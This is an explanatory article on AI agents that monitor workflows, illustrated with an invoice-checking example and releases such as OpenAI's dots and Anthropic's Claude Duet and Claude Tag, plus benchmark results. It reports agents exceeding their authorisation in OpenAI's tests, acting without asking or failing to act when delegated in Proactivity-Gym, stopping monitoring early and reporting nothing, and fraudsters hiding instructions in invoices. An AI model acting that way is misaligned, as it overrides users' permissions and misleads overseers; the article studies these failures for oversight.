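# AI agents that monitor workflows, flag items and propose actions: what they can do and how to oversee them

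## What a monitoring agent is

A monitoring agent is an AI system that watches an ongoing process, such as an inbox, a payment queue or a set of servers, without waiting for someone to ask each time. When something in the process seems to need attention, the agent can point it out to a person, prepare a response, or carry the response out. Most current monitoring agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers also use the terms ambient, proactive and always-on agents, which overlap but don't mean exactly the same thing. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) describes agents that listen to a stream of events and act on it, sometimes on several events at once. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes anticipation, describing a proactive agent as one that addresses needs and problems without an explicit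 request.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, and 100 of them have a real problem, such as a supplier billing twice for one delivery or someone replacing the supplier's bank account with another. The company's monitoring agent reads every invoice. It can flag an invoice to a clerk in the accounts department, draft a query to the supplier, or hold or release the payment. Over twenty working days, the agent reads 500 invoices a day, five of them bad. An agent that never flagged an invoice would be right about 99% of them but useless, because it would miss every bad one.

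### From trigger to action

The work starts with a trigger, which can be a schedule, an event, or the agent's own periodic check. OpenClaw's *Automation*, a documentation page for a personal agent, covers all three. A schedule might call for a report at nine every morning, and an event might be a new email or a signal from another program. In the periodic check, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat, the agent looks for anything that needs attention every 30 minutes, unless the user changes the interval. The invoice agent's main trigger is an event, the arrival of an invoice. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a commercial product that starts the same way, with a background program that watches a mailbox. But a supplier's failure to answer a query produces no event, so only a schedule or a periodic check will catch it.

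Once running, the agent reads from the sources that its deployer, the organisation using it, has connected. In this example, these are the mailbox, supplier records, purchase orders and payment history. The agent cannot see anything else. If a supplier phoned the purchasing department last week to say it had changed banks, the agent finds only an account number that does not match.

The agent builds a picture of the situation from what it has read. Oh and colleagues call this situation modelling, and their picture includes the user's goals and preferences, the state of the work, deadlines and available resources. They also want the agent to keep observed facts separate from inferences. In the case of the changed account number, the new number and the Friday payment date are facts. The agent is inferring when it judges that the change looks suspicious or that the clerk is too busy to welcome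 an interruption.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction about permission. In its model, a separate ledger records what the agent may do, to what, for which purpose and until when, and only a verified grant, change or withdrawal of consent can alter it. If a clerk has approved forty releases in a row, those approvals do not authorise the forty-first, even if the pattern strongly suggests that the clerk would approve it.

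Then comes the decision whether anything deserves attention. Tang and colleagues give the agent four options (stay silent, ask, assist or act) and treat silence as a choice with a value of its own. The agent should intervene only when the best intervention open to it is worth more than waiting. For a single invoice, a much simplified version of that comparison is to flag when

p × L > c

where p is the probability of a real problem, L the loss that a check would prevent, and c the cost of the check, including the interruption. If a check costs £10 and an average problem costs £500, the agent should flag any invoice with more than a 2% chance of being bad. An invoice with nothing unusual about it sits at or below the overall rate of 1%, so the agent stays silent. A changed bank account might raise the figure to 30%. Waiting can also be worthwhile for the information it brings: if payment is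 three weeks off, tomorrow's post may contain the missing delivery note.

Tang and colleagues offer their mathematics as a language for analysis and do not assume that existing agents compute it. Actual agents can be much cruder. In one version of OpenClaw, a model that finds nothing to report replies with a fixed acknowledgement phrase. The software looks for the phrase at the start or end of the reply, removes it, and discards the rest if it is no longer than about 300 characters. This rule would also discard a short warning that ended with the phrase, and the documentation tells users to keep the phrase out of alerts. OpenClaw also postpones the periodic check while the agent is busy with other work. The absence of an alert can therefore mean that the agent found nothing, misjudged what it found, or did not look.

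The agent can stay silent, raise a flag, make a proposal or act immediately. A flag is an item brought to a person's attention. A proposal is a specific action that the agent has prepared but that has not yet taken effect. In the next round, the agent takes into account what happened, including the response of the reviewer (the person who accepts, changes or rejects a proposal).

### The model and the harness

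A monitoring agent combines two pieces of software, a language model and a harness. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is everything that is not the model. A language model takes in text, and often images, and returns text. On its own it cannot remember yesterday's invoices, run a program, look up a live account balance or pay anyone. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model only outputs a structured request to use a tool, and the harness carries out the request and returns the result. Some developers use "harness" only for this running code and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but the broader sense of "harness" is common.

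In the invoice agent, the harness detects the new email, extracts the invoice and passes it to the model along with the supplier's record. The model reads both and writes a request for the last year of payments, which the harness fetches. The model compares the account numbers, concludes that the latest one is new, and writes a second request to hold the payment. The harness checks whether the agent has permission to do that. If so, the hold takes effect; otherwise, the harness stores the request and alerts the clerk.

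That last step is an approval gate, a point where software holds an action until a reviewer or a preset rule allows it. The agent therefore has to be able to stop partway and resume hours later. Chase describes how LangGraph, a toolkit from LangChain, makes this possible by saving the agent's state after each action.

The division matters a great deal for oversight. A deployer can write "never release a payment without approval" into the model's instructions, or can have the harness block any release that lacks an approval. Both belong to the harness under Trivedy's definition, but the written instruction works only if the model follows it. The block works even when the model has misread the invoice or followed instructions that a fraudster hid in it.

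### Alert rules and chatbots

Companies monitored payments automatically long before language models existed. A fixed alert rule fires whenever a set condition is met, such as an invoice exceeding £10,000. Anyone can read the rule and know in advance what it will do, but it will miss a forged invoice for £900 unless someone has written another rule to catch it. An agent can notice that two invoices with different numbers and wording bill the same delivery, which is hard to express as a fixed rule. Agents are less predictable, though, because they may handle the same case differently on different days. Oh and colleagues ran each of their test scenarios three times per type of user to allow for this variation.

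A system that alerts the user without being asked is not necessarily an agent in this sense. Tang and colleagues point out that a timer does this too, but the user set the time beforehand, so there is nothing left for the timer to decide. Fixed rules and an agent's judgement are easy to combine. Plain rules often trigger the agent, which then judges what to do. A company would be wise to use a rule to catch exact duplicates of an invoice number, since the rule never misses them.

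Unlike a monitoring agent, a chatbot does nothing until someone types a message. Chase complains about the overhead of chat, since the user has to open it and ask every time, and can hold only one conversation at once. The difference that matters more for oversight is who chooses which items to check. A clerk who pastes an invoice into a chatbot already has doubts about it. When a monitoring agent makes the selection, the clerk may see half a dozen invoices a day and never open the other 490 or so.

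### How far the agent goes

Chase sorts interactions between an agent and a person into three patterns, using an email assistant as the example. The agent can notify the person, for instance about a document that needs a signature the agent has no power to give. It can question the person when it needs information only they have, such as whether they want to attend a conference. Or it can submit an action for review, such as a draft of an outgoing email, which the person approves, edits or sends back with comments.

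Oh and colleagues sort by depth of intervention, meaning how far the agent proceeds by itself. At the "prepare" level, it gathers or organises material without showing it to anyone or changing anything. At "suggest", it presents its work for review. At "execute", it acts without further confirmation. The two schemes only partly match, as the invoice agent shows.

| What the agent does | Pattern in Chase | Depth in Oh and colleagues |
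|---|---|---|
| Collects a supplier's past invoices in case the clerk needs them | none | prepare |
| Flags a changed bank account | notify | suggest |
| Asks the clerk whether a second delivery arrived | question | no clear place |
| Drafts a query to the supplier and waits for approval | review | suggest |
| Holds or releases a payment unprompted | none, or notify afterwards | execute |

Chase's patterns describe what the person has to do, so none of them covers an agent that requires nothing from anyone. The scale of depth covers that case, but it puts a bare warning and a finished draft at the same depth, even though a clerk can approve a draft with one click and has to investigate a warning. An agent can also move from one depth to the next within a single task. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* mentions a tester whose agent noticed an unbilled article, prepared the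 invoice, and sent it after the tester approved it.

Depth is set for each action and each person, not for an agent as a whole. In a shopping scenario that Oh and colleagues wrote for their tests, three invented users want the same monitor and cable for £160. All three let the agent read their records and keep private notes. One wants to approve even the saving of a purchase plan, another lets the agent save the plan but not place the order, and the most permissive allows both. Even that user insists on approving any later claim for a replacement or partial refund.

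### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight usually distinguish between a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who watches the agent work and can stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) separates the two by what happens if the person does nothing. If the output cannot take effect without the person's endorsement, the person is in the loop, however routine the endorsement has become. If the process would run to its end anyway, and the person can only veto, change or confirm it, the person is on the loop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) adds a third position, out of the loop, where the agent acts alone with occasional guidance.

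Suppose the company pays its suppliers every Friday and the agent flags an invoice on Wednesday. The clerk is on the loop if the payment goes out on Friday unless they object, and in the loop if it waits until they release it. The flag may look the same on screen in both cases, but if the clerk is away, the company could pay a fraudster under the first arrangement or keep an honest supplier waiting under the second.

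A person on the loop also needs to be able to intervene. Chase (2024), in *UX for Agents, Part 2*, says the person should be able to see every step the agent took, pause the agent, return to a wrong choice (for example, at step four of ten) and let the work resume from there. This works for drafts and program code, but it works for payments only before the money leaves the account, so a clerk on the loop needs a delay between the agent's decision and the transfer.

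Ordinary usage is looser than these definitions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that "human in the loop" covers giving feedback and labelling data as well as making decisions, and Chase applies it to all three patterns, including notifications that don't hold up any action. A provider, the company that builds and supplies the agent, can therefore promise a human in the loop even if that person only receives messages. The paper also observes that an agent's user is now often its overseer too. The clerk who relies on the invoice agent to get through 500 invoices a day is also supposed to catch its mistakes.

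That leaves a deployer with three questions. Who is accountable when the agent lets a forged invoice through or delays an honest supplier's payment? Which staff and suppliers know that the agent is watching their work or reading their invoices? At what point does its suggestion effectively become the decision because the person who can refuse it no longer does?

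## What current agents can watch, flag and draft

The invoice agent is a made-up example, but companies now sell products that can do much of its work. In September and October 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a personal agent that watches one user's email, calendar and other accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell agents that a whole team shares. In their announcements, the companies describe at length what these agents can do but give very few figures on how often they do it well.

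### OpenAI's dots

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. The dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reported that a dot could connect to more than 4,000 apps at launch. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* now reports more than 10,000 plugins, the add-ons that link a dot to services such as Gmail and Google Drive.

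Only subscribers to the more expensive plans could use dots at first. OpenAI extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan at the start of December, as Bonifacic reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). Plus subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, which OpenAI had left out of the September launch for individuals, have access too. The December update also added a view where users can watch and stop a dot's current tasks.

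A dot starts work when its user asks and can take on recurring jobs. When it has no assignment, it looks through the connected apps for something useful to do. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* calls this "proactive research" and says the dot can only read while doing it. Since late October, some US subscribers have also been able to receive texts from their dot, including updates they did not ask for.

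ChatGPT has a separate feature for tasks that start from events. An OpenAI help page lists new Gmail messages, new channel messages in Slack (a workplace messaging app), and activity on GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) as triggers. A small company could use it to run an invoice check whenever a matching email arrived, without setting up a dot.

The most useful examples of what OpenAI's Dots agents flag involve things that have not happened. InfoCity's *OpenAI открыла доступ к ИИ-агентам Dots для подписчиков ChatGPT Plus* (2026) describes a dot that follows a user's negotiations with potential customers, reminds the user of earlier promises, finds deals where the correspondence has stopped, and drafts emails to restart it. In another example, a dot tracks the price of something the user has bought. If the price drops, it checks the rules for refunding the difference and starts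 the claim once the user approves.

In some of OpenAI's other examples, dots do more of the work themselves. A dot can investigate a bug as soon as someone mentions it in Slack, or update a sales proposal as the customer's requirements change, an example from Mint's *OpenAI's Dots can act on your behalf*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* also describes a dot that reruns a scientist's analyses when new data arrives. In cases like these, the user receives the flag and the proposal together, and so may first learn of a bug from the dot's explanation of it.

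All of those examples come from OpenAI. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried a dot himself. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that it turned down a radio appearance that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped to fill in a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. After this limited testing, Newton was more impressed with dots than with the rival agents. But a short trial reveals what an agent does much better than what it overlooks, because Newton could judge each email the dot drafted but could easily have missed an unanswered message that the dot had also missed. The dots also stumbled several times during live demonstrations at the launch.

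Mint reports that OpenAI's safety documentation describes tests in which a dot's authorisation changed partway through a series of tasks. In some of them, the dot did more than it was allowed to do. OpenAI rated these breaches as moderate and reported no severe ones. Other tests, which simulated attempts to hijack the agent, showed that dots needed to get better at handling sensitive disclosures and asking for confirmation.

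The product is also changing quickly. In November Thibault Sottiaux, who leads ChatGPT's engineering, wrote that he was seeing "a lot more positives" about the dots' proactivity after many improvements, though he gave no numbers. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026), which quotes his message, reports that dots can now run on GPT-6.1 Terra as well as the original GPT-6 Astra. A company that was annoyed by a dot's interruptions in October might have a different experience in December, and a good trial in October doesn't guarantee good behaviour after the next change of model.

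### Muse, Gemini Spark and Duet

Meta released Muse in September, a few weeks before dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* describes it as a consumer product for booking travel and managing email. Like a dot, it runs in the background on a cloud computer, connects to other apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. Muse is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta therefore has a financial interest in the purchases Muse proposes, which matters when the agent brings up an offer the user wasn't looking for. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated about 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks, a measure of demand rather than of the quality of the agent's judgement. CBS News also names Google's Gemini Spark as a competitor to Muse and dots.

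Anthropic opened a research preview of its personal agent, Claude Duet, on 21 October. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports that only US subscribers to the Pro and Max plans can join, and Anthropic admits them gradually from a waiting list. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) listed no wider release as of 12 November.

Duet can connect to more than 6,000 apps and plugins, including Gmail and Slack, and uses its own browser for websites that have no direct connection. But Yelp and Delta Air Lines have reportedly moved to block several AI companies' agents from their sites, so a personal agent may be unable to watch a page that its user can open.

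Each morning, Duet sends a brief that summarises the day's priorities from email, calendars and other connected apps. During the day, it monitors the same sources and flags only what it judges to need a person's attention. Anthropic is still adjusting how often Duet checks accounts and contacts users. In Anthropic's examples, Duet looks through Stripe (payments) or QuickBooks (bookkeeping) for unpaid invoices, prepares payroll for review, routes contracts for signature and builds a financial forecast. A separate tab tracks Duet's tasks, and only the user can mark one as complete.

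Anthropic says that Duet can misjudge urgency or misread context, and that it is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets. A mistake about urgency can make a correct flag arrive too late to be useful. Suppose the invoice agent worked like Duet and found a changed bank account at noon, with the payment due to go out at five. If it treated the change as routine and held it for the next morning's brief instead of alerting the clerk immediately, the clerk would see the warning after the money had left. If the agent misread context, it might draft a stern reminder to a customer whose bill the owner had agreed over the phone to waive.

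Duet's background monitoring and larger tasks both count towards the limits of the user's plan. Monitoring uses some of this allowance even when it finds nothing, so more frequent checks leave less for everything else.

### Workspace agents

Unlike personal agents, which follow one person's affairs, OpenAI's workspace agents belong to a team, whose members build an agent once and share it. OpenAI introduced them in April 2026 and made them generally available to its business and education customers on 22 May, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026). To build one, a team describes a job it does often, and ChatGPT helps define the steps, connect the tools and test the result. The agent can run on a schedule or pick up requests in Slack as they come in.

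OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes several agents that its teams have built. One monitors Slack, support channels and public forums, and turns feedback into prioritised tickets and a weekly summary. Another checks employees' requests for new software against the list of approved tools and recommends what to do next. A sales agent researches potential customers, scores them against the team's criteria and drafts follow-up emails. A risk agent researches outside vendors for signs of sanctions exposure, weak finances or a bad reputation, and writes a structured report. The risk agent would be the most useful of these to run alongside the invoice agent, because it examines a supplier before the first bill arrives.

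OpenAI's accountants use an agent for the month-end close, when they complete and check the books for the month. The agent prepares journal entries, reconciles balance sheet accounts and analyses variances, which are differences between the expected and actual figures. It also produces workpapers containing the underlying inputs and control totals. A control total is a sum that should match across two sets of records, so a reviewer can use it to check for missing entries without redoing the work. OpenAI says the agent finishes in minutes, but doesn't say how many corrections the accountants then make.

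Ankur Bhatt, who works on AI engineering at Rippling, a software company and OpenAI customer, says that a sales consultant there built an agent without help from engineers. The agent researches accounts, summarises recorded calls and posts briefs on each deal to the team's Slack channel. He says this work used to take sales representatives five or six hours a week. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, and the hours saved don't show whether the briefs were accurate.

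The usage statistics available when workspace agents launched have the same gap. They show how many times an agent has run and how many people use it. A company could see that its invoice agent ran 10,000 times in a month and not know how many of that month's 100 bad invoices it caught.

### How Claude Tag decides when to speak

On 23 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which adds Claude to a Slack channel as a shared assistant, for customers on its Team and Enterprise plans. According to Engadget's *Sorry, Slackbot. Claude is taking your job*, everyone in the channel can see what Claude is working on and continue a conversation that a colleague started. People can assign Claude a task by typing @Claude. Quartz (2026) reported that it also monitors the channel and acts on its own, so it must keep deciding whether to join conversations uninvited.

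Until August, a classifier made that decision. It was a lightweight model that looked at each new message on its own and sorted it as a yes or a no. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) illustrates the weakness of this approach. Two engineers, Priya and Devon, are working on the same bug from different directions. Priya posts a theory, and Devon posts evidence that bears on it. Neither has time to investigate, and neither asks for help. The classifier answers no to each message. Each answer is right for that message alone, but together they leave an obvious piece of work undone.

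The invoice agent would have the same trouble with double billing. Two invoices for one delivery can each look normal, with a real supplier, a plausible amount and the right bank account. An agent that judges invoices one at a time can't find the problem, because it shows only when the two are compared.

Anthropic removed the classifier in an update on 13 August. Claude now looks at all the messages in the channel, along with its memory and any standing instructions from the team, and makes one of four moves:

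- It replies in the channel if the answer is short, can be verified and would be new to the people there.
- It opens a thread, a side conversation attached to a message, and begins longer work if the message deserves it.
- It passes the message to a piece of work that it already has under way.
- It says nothing.

In the engineers' case, Claude opens a thread, starts investigating and brings both of them in. If Devon later posts an update, Claude can add it to that investigation instead of starting another. It can also connect two investigations that turn out to concern the same bug. The old classifier could only answer yes or no, so it couldn't link new information to work already under way.

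Anthropic considers an annoying agent worse than an unhelpful one and expects Claude to stay silent on most messages in most channels. To shape this behaviour, it grades Claude's choices on criteria that include how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person in the channel is better placed to answer. Teams can adjust the behaviour in plain language, for example by telling Claude to join in on anything about a particular project. Any member can switch off automatic responses in a channel.

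Claude pays closer attention to some channels than to others. If it repeatedly concludes that it has nothing to add in a channel, it becomes inactive there until someone tags it.

These choices make sense for a chat channel, where people can usually ask for help if they need it, but they would suit the invoice agent badly. For invoices, a missed flag does far more harm than a needless one, so Anthropic's preference should be reversed. Letting the agent sleep would be even worse, because long stretches with nothing to report are normal in this work. When 1% of invoices are bad, the chance that 100 in a row are clean is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent that took such a stretch as a sign that it wasn't needed would be asleep when the forged invoice arrived. Anthropic doesn't say how many uneventful messages it takes to put Claude to sleep.

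Anthropic reports that the update made Claude "roughly 30% better" at deciding when to respond unprompted, but doesn't say what it measured. Suppose Claude was right 60% of the time before the update. It would now be right 72% of the time if wrong choices fell by 30%, 78% if right choices rose by 30%, or 90% if accuracy rose by 30 percentage points.

A single figure also combines two kinds of mistake, intervening needlessly and staying silent when help was needed. Suppose the invoice agent makes 50 mistakes a day, of which 48 are needless flags and two are missed bad invoices. An update that reduced the needless flags to 33 would cut its mistakes by 30%. The clerk would have fewer flags to check, but the same two bad invoices would still get through and the company would lose just as much money.

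The starting point matters too, because an agent that never responded would already score well in most channels, as it would with the invoices. Anthropic doesn't report how many messages it tested, what share of them deserved a response, whether people or another model judged the answers, or whether the messages came from its own channels or its customers'. The engineers' example alone is convincing evidence that the new design is an improvement. The 30% figure adds little to that evidence, and a deployer can't use it to predict how many interruptions or missed problems to expect.

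### Software faults, security findings and invoices

Monitoring agents are well suited to investigating software faults because much of the evidence is already in messages, code and records that they can read. In Claude Tag's investigation of the engineers' bug and a dot's response to a bug report in Slack, the agent notices a report, gathers evidence and suggests a possible cause. These examples show how the work could go, but neither includes a success rate.

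Codex Security Cloud, which OpenAI announced on the same day as dots, scans a company's code on GitHub for security weaknesses. It runs on demand or on a schedule, and it also checks each new commit (a saved change to the code). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then investigates the findings, removes duplicates and prepares fixes for a person to review. This differs from sorting live security alerts, such as a login from an unfamiliar country, where an attack may already be in progress and there is less time to decide.

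Removing duplicates can save reviewers a lot of work, since one weakness may show up in many places. But two findings that look alike may need separate fixes, and if the agent merges them, the reviewer sees only one. Similarly, two invoices from one supplier for the same amount can be a double bill or charges for two real deliveries. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how many of the findings prove to be genuine or how often a proposed fix works. Without those figures, a buyer can't tell whether the agent saves a security team time or just shifts its work from finding weaknesses to checking fixes.

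OpenAI is also developing specialist dots, each with its own identity and credentials, that would do a defined job inside a company. The Free Press Journal reports that early internal tests cover procurement, invoice processing, customer support and contracting. OpenAI is working with Microsoft to bring these dots into Agent 365.

The table gives typical examples from the companies' descriptions. Most of these agents can do more if their users connect more apps, and many of the actions in the last column need approval.

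| Agent | Watches | Flags | Drafts or prepares | Can execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | Connected apps, web pages, prices | Stalled deals, forgotten promises, price drops, schedule changes | Follow-up emails, invoices, sales proposals, refund claims | Sending an invoice, booking a restaurant, ordering groceries |
| Claude Duet | Email, calendar, team messages, business apps | The day's priorities, unpaid invoices, items it considers urgent | Payroll, job postings, financial forecasts | Sending messages, making purchases; no transfers between accounts or securities trades |
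| Workspace agents | Slack, support channels, public forums, sales leads | Customer feedback, new issues, risky vendors | Emails, weekly reports, journal entries, reconciliations | Filing tickets, answering employees' questions, updating customer records |
| Claude Tag | Messages in its Slack channels | Answers the channel lacks, links between messages | Investigations in threads | Posting replies, starting work within its permissions |
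| Codex Security Cloud | Program code and new commits | Security weaknesses | Fixes for review | Running scans on a schedule |

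## Testing and tuning what the agent flags

A company can test a monitoring agent by giving it cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. Recall is the share of real problems that the agent flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the agent flags. The companies that sell the agents described above publish almost none of these figures, but since late 2025 researchers have built several public tests, or benchmarks, that measure parts of the job.

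### Watching, searching and knowing when to help

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks that consist largely of waiting. The agent works in one of ten imitation web applications, such as an email inbox or a share-trading site, while scripted events play out over ten minutes. In 38 tasks the agent only has to watch, for example until a share reaches a certain price. In another 42 it must also do something, such as open each conversation to look for an attachment. In the remaining 20 the event it is waiting for never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. Without those 20, an agent could score well by waiting nine and a half minutes and then announcing that the event had occurred.

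The researchers tested each model with two waiting tools, one at a time. The "sleep" tool pauses the agent for a set time, after which the model looks at the page again. The "wait for" tool compares the page with its earlier state every second and calls the model only when something has changed. GPT-5.4 completed 75 tasks with "wait for" and 68 with "sleep". The older GPT-4o and the small Qwen 3.5 9B completed between 46 and 49 with either tool.

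The tool made a much bigger difference to cost. GPT-5.4's median cost per task was $0.23 with "wait for" and $1.17 with "sleep", though its median reaction was slower with "wait for" (52 seconds against 42). When the researchers stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the gap widened to $0.48 against $4.65, and the agent with "wait for" also completed more tasks, 69 against 56. With "sleep", GPT-5.4 tended to stop monitoring early and report that it had found nothing. A buyer can therefore learn rather little about how well an agent will monitor from its model alone.

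The invoice agent avoids much of this expense because an arriving email wakes it. In the same test, GPT-5.4 with "wait for" completed 92% of the tasks that needed only watching but 50% of those that needed action. It often failed the action tasks because the evidence was not visible until it opened something. That is more worrying for the invoice agent than the expense, because evidence of a bad invoice is usually in an attachment or an old record.

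*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROBE, a benchmark that tests that kind of search. Each of its 1,000 cases contains about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents belonging to an invented employee, roughly as much text as a novel. They contain one unstated problem, such as a stalled review. The agent has to find the relevant documents, identify the problem, and choose the one action out of about 25 that would resolve it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for the best score on choosing the action, at 40%, with half marks given for partly correct answers.

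The models lost many of those marks early in the task. GPT-5 found only 59% of the relevant documents, and when the leading models named the wrong problem, they had usually misjudged the root cause. Once they had identified the problem, they seldom chose the wrong type of action, but they often omitted a detail, such as the recipient, or got it wrong. Three people who tried a version cut to about 1,000 tokens (a page or two) averaged 71% on identifying the problem and 67% on the action. They scored higher than the models, but their task was much easier because the researchers had removed the irrelevant documents.

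PROBE doesn't test whether an agent stays quiet when it should, because every case contains a problem. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with more than 500 hours of real work recorded on volunteers' computers, mostly students', with a screenshot every second. The recordings contain about 28,500 events, and in about a quarter of them the person turned to an AI assistant. The agent sees the preceding five minutes and has to predict whether the person is about to want help. To make this difficult, the researchers compared moments when the person turned to an assistant with similar moments when the person carried on alone.

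Most of the models offered help nearly all the time. GPT-4o-mini, given a plain instruction, had a recall of 96% and a precision of 53%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most accurate, at 64%, with a recall of 81% and a precision of 61%. These figures fit a test in which half the moments call for help. Always offering help on such a test would give 100% recall and 50% precision, which GPT-4o-mini barely improved on.

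Training the small Llama 3.1 8B on 741 examples of real behaviour raised its accuracy from 57% to 74%. The same number of examples invented by a language model raised it only to 62%. One difference was that people ask for help in bursts with long gaps between them, while the invented data spread the requests much more evenly. A company that tunes its invoice agent on made-up invoices instead of real ones should expect a similar shortfall.

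*ProAgentBench* also counts help as needed only at the moments when people asked an AI for it, so it treats a problem that nobody noticed as a moment when no help was needed. This is a limitation for testing the invoice agent, because the main reason to have one is to catch problems that people don't notice.

The newest of these tests, *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), replays events up to a certain point, then lets the agent look up records before it takes one action or none. Twenty annotators assessed 8,000 responses by ten models in 400 everyday scenarios. They accepted 73% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 70% from Claude Opus 5.5. Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far.

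The two leading models took no action in about 30% of cases, while seven of the other eight took no action in 5% or fewer. Restraint seems to be a large part of why the leaders did better, but annotators judged between a fifth and a quarter of their silences to be mistakes. That may be a good tradeoff for someone who dislikes interruptions, but it would be a bad one for invoices, as would Claude Tag's tendency to stay quiet.

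### Going further than the user wanted

Oh and colleagues tested agents over a longer period with Proactivity-Gym, a set of ten hand-written scenarios. Each scenario lasts seven to ten simulated days, and later events depend on what the agent did earlier. The team ran 23 combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for useful work, 65 out of 100.

The agents were much worse at deferring tasks. At one point in each scenario, two tasks compete for the same time or resource. The agent passes only if it takes up the urgent one and explicitly defers the other, so an agent that silently leaves the second task for later fails. By this strict measure, Opus 5 passed in 62% of runs in the OpenClaw harness and 41% in Claude Code, and no other model passed in more than 26%. The agents often picked the right task to do now but seldom said when they would return to the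 other one.

No combination matched the user's preferred depth of intervention (prepare, suggest or execute) on more than 54% of tasks. Many of the errors were too cautious. When the user had told the agent to go ahead by itself, it failed to make a valid attempt 77% of the time. HALO's annotators complained mostly of the opposite fault, but the two results are compatible because an agent can be too quick to bring something up and too slow to use the authority it has. The main Gym runs had extended reasoning switched off, although turning it on for GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed how well it matched the user's preferred depth.

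Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people, 24 of them students, how they would react to such mistakes. The participants imagined they were the agent's user, read logs of its work over a simulated week and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. In one log, the user tells the agent to ask before adding any study session to the calendar. On day two it asks. On day four it adds a session first and reports it afterwards. The session is correct and clashes with nothing.

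Across the logs, trust still fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent acted at the wrong depth after acting at the right one, and rose by an average of only 1.27 points when it returned to the right depth. These averages include both agents that overstepped and agents that kept asking after the user had told them to go ahead. One participant saw no great harm in the result but said that "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested."

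Participants had to choose between an agent that did flawed work but involved the user as much as the user wanted, and one that did flawless work but involved the user too much or too little. When the user wanted to approve each action, participants chose the flawed agent, which asked first, 68% of the time. When the user had delegated the task, they chose the flawed agent, which acted without asking, only 15% of the time. So people in this study tolerated needless questions more readily than unauthorised actions.

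The study is small, and its participants had nothing at stake and never used the agent. It measured what they said about trust, and lower trust could be a good thing if it led a clerk to check the invoice agent's work more carefully, as it might. But the study exposes a weakness in automated testing. The language models that Oh and colleagues used as judges rated Opus 5 at 4.7 out of 5 for being understandable and gave it high marks for reliability, even though it chose the wrong depth on almost half its tasks. A company that lets one model grade another should have people check separately whether the agent stayed within its permissions.

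### How far the scores can be trusted

Some of these scores are already out of date. In SentinelBench, GPT-5.4 scored 27 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. The two models that tied for first in PROBE came out in August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both several times. ProAgentBench appeared in February 2026 but tested models released in 2025 or earlier. An agent bought today may do better than the models in either benchmark. HALO is a better guide to current performance because it includes Opus 5.5, but even there the best model failed in more than a quarter of cases.

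Simulated tests will still have limits as models improve. The conditions in SentinelBench are mostly objective, such as a number of stars or a name, and they usually stay true once they become true. Real requests can be much vaguer, such as "Tell me if a supplier looks suspicious," and the chance to act can expire, as when a payment must be stopped by five o'clock. Scripted scenarios also don't include fraudsters who learn which invoices get through and send more of them.

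Most tests are short as well. *VibeLifeBench* (Z.Y., Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extended simulated tasks over several weeks, and leading models often missed changes and became less coherent as the work went on. Many tests also allow only one correct moment to speak, which may be too strict. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) asked participants in real group chats about timing and found it necessary to accept several moments as right.

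A benchmark uses its own mix of problems and harmless items and its own weighting of mistakes. A deployer has to supply the mix and weighting that fit its own workflow.

### When a flag is worth raising

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described a way to decide when a program should act. He used the example of LookOut, which read incoming email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned in it. LookOut could only estimate whether the user wanted a meeting, so it had to weigh the benefit of acting against the disruption of interrupting the user.

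The same reasoning applies to a flag. Let p be the probability that an invoice has a real problem. Let B be the net benefit of flagging a bad invoice, compared with staying silent about it, and C the cost of flagging a good one. If the agent raises the flag, it gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Flagging is therefore better than silence when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

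p > C / (B + C).

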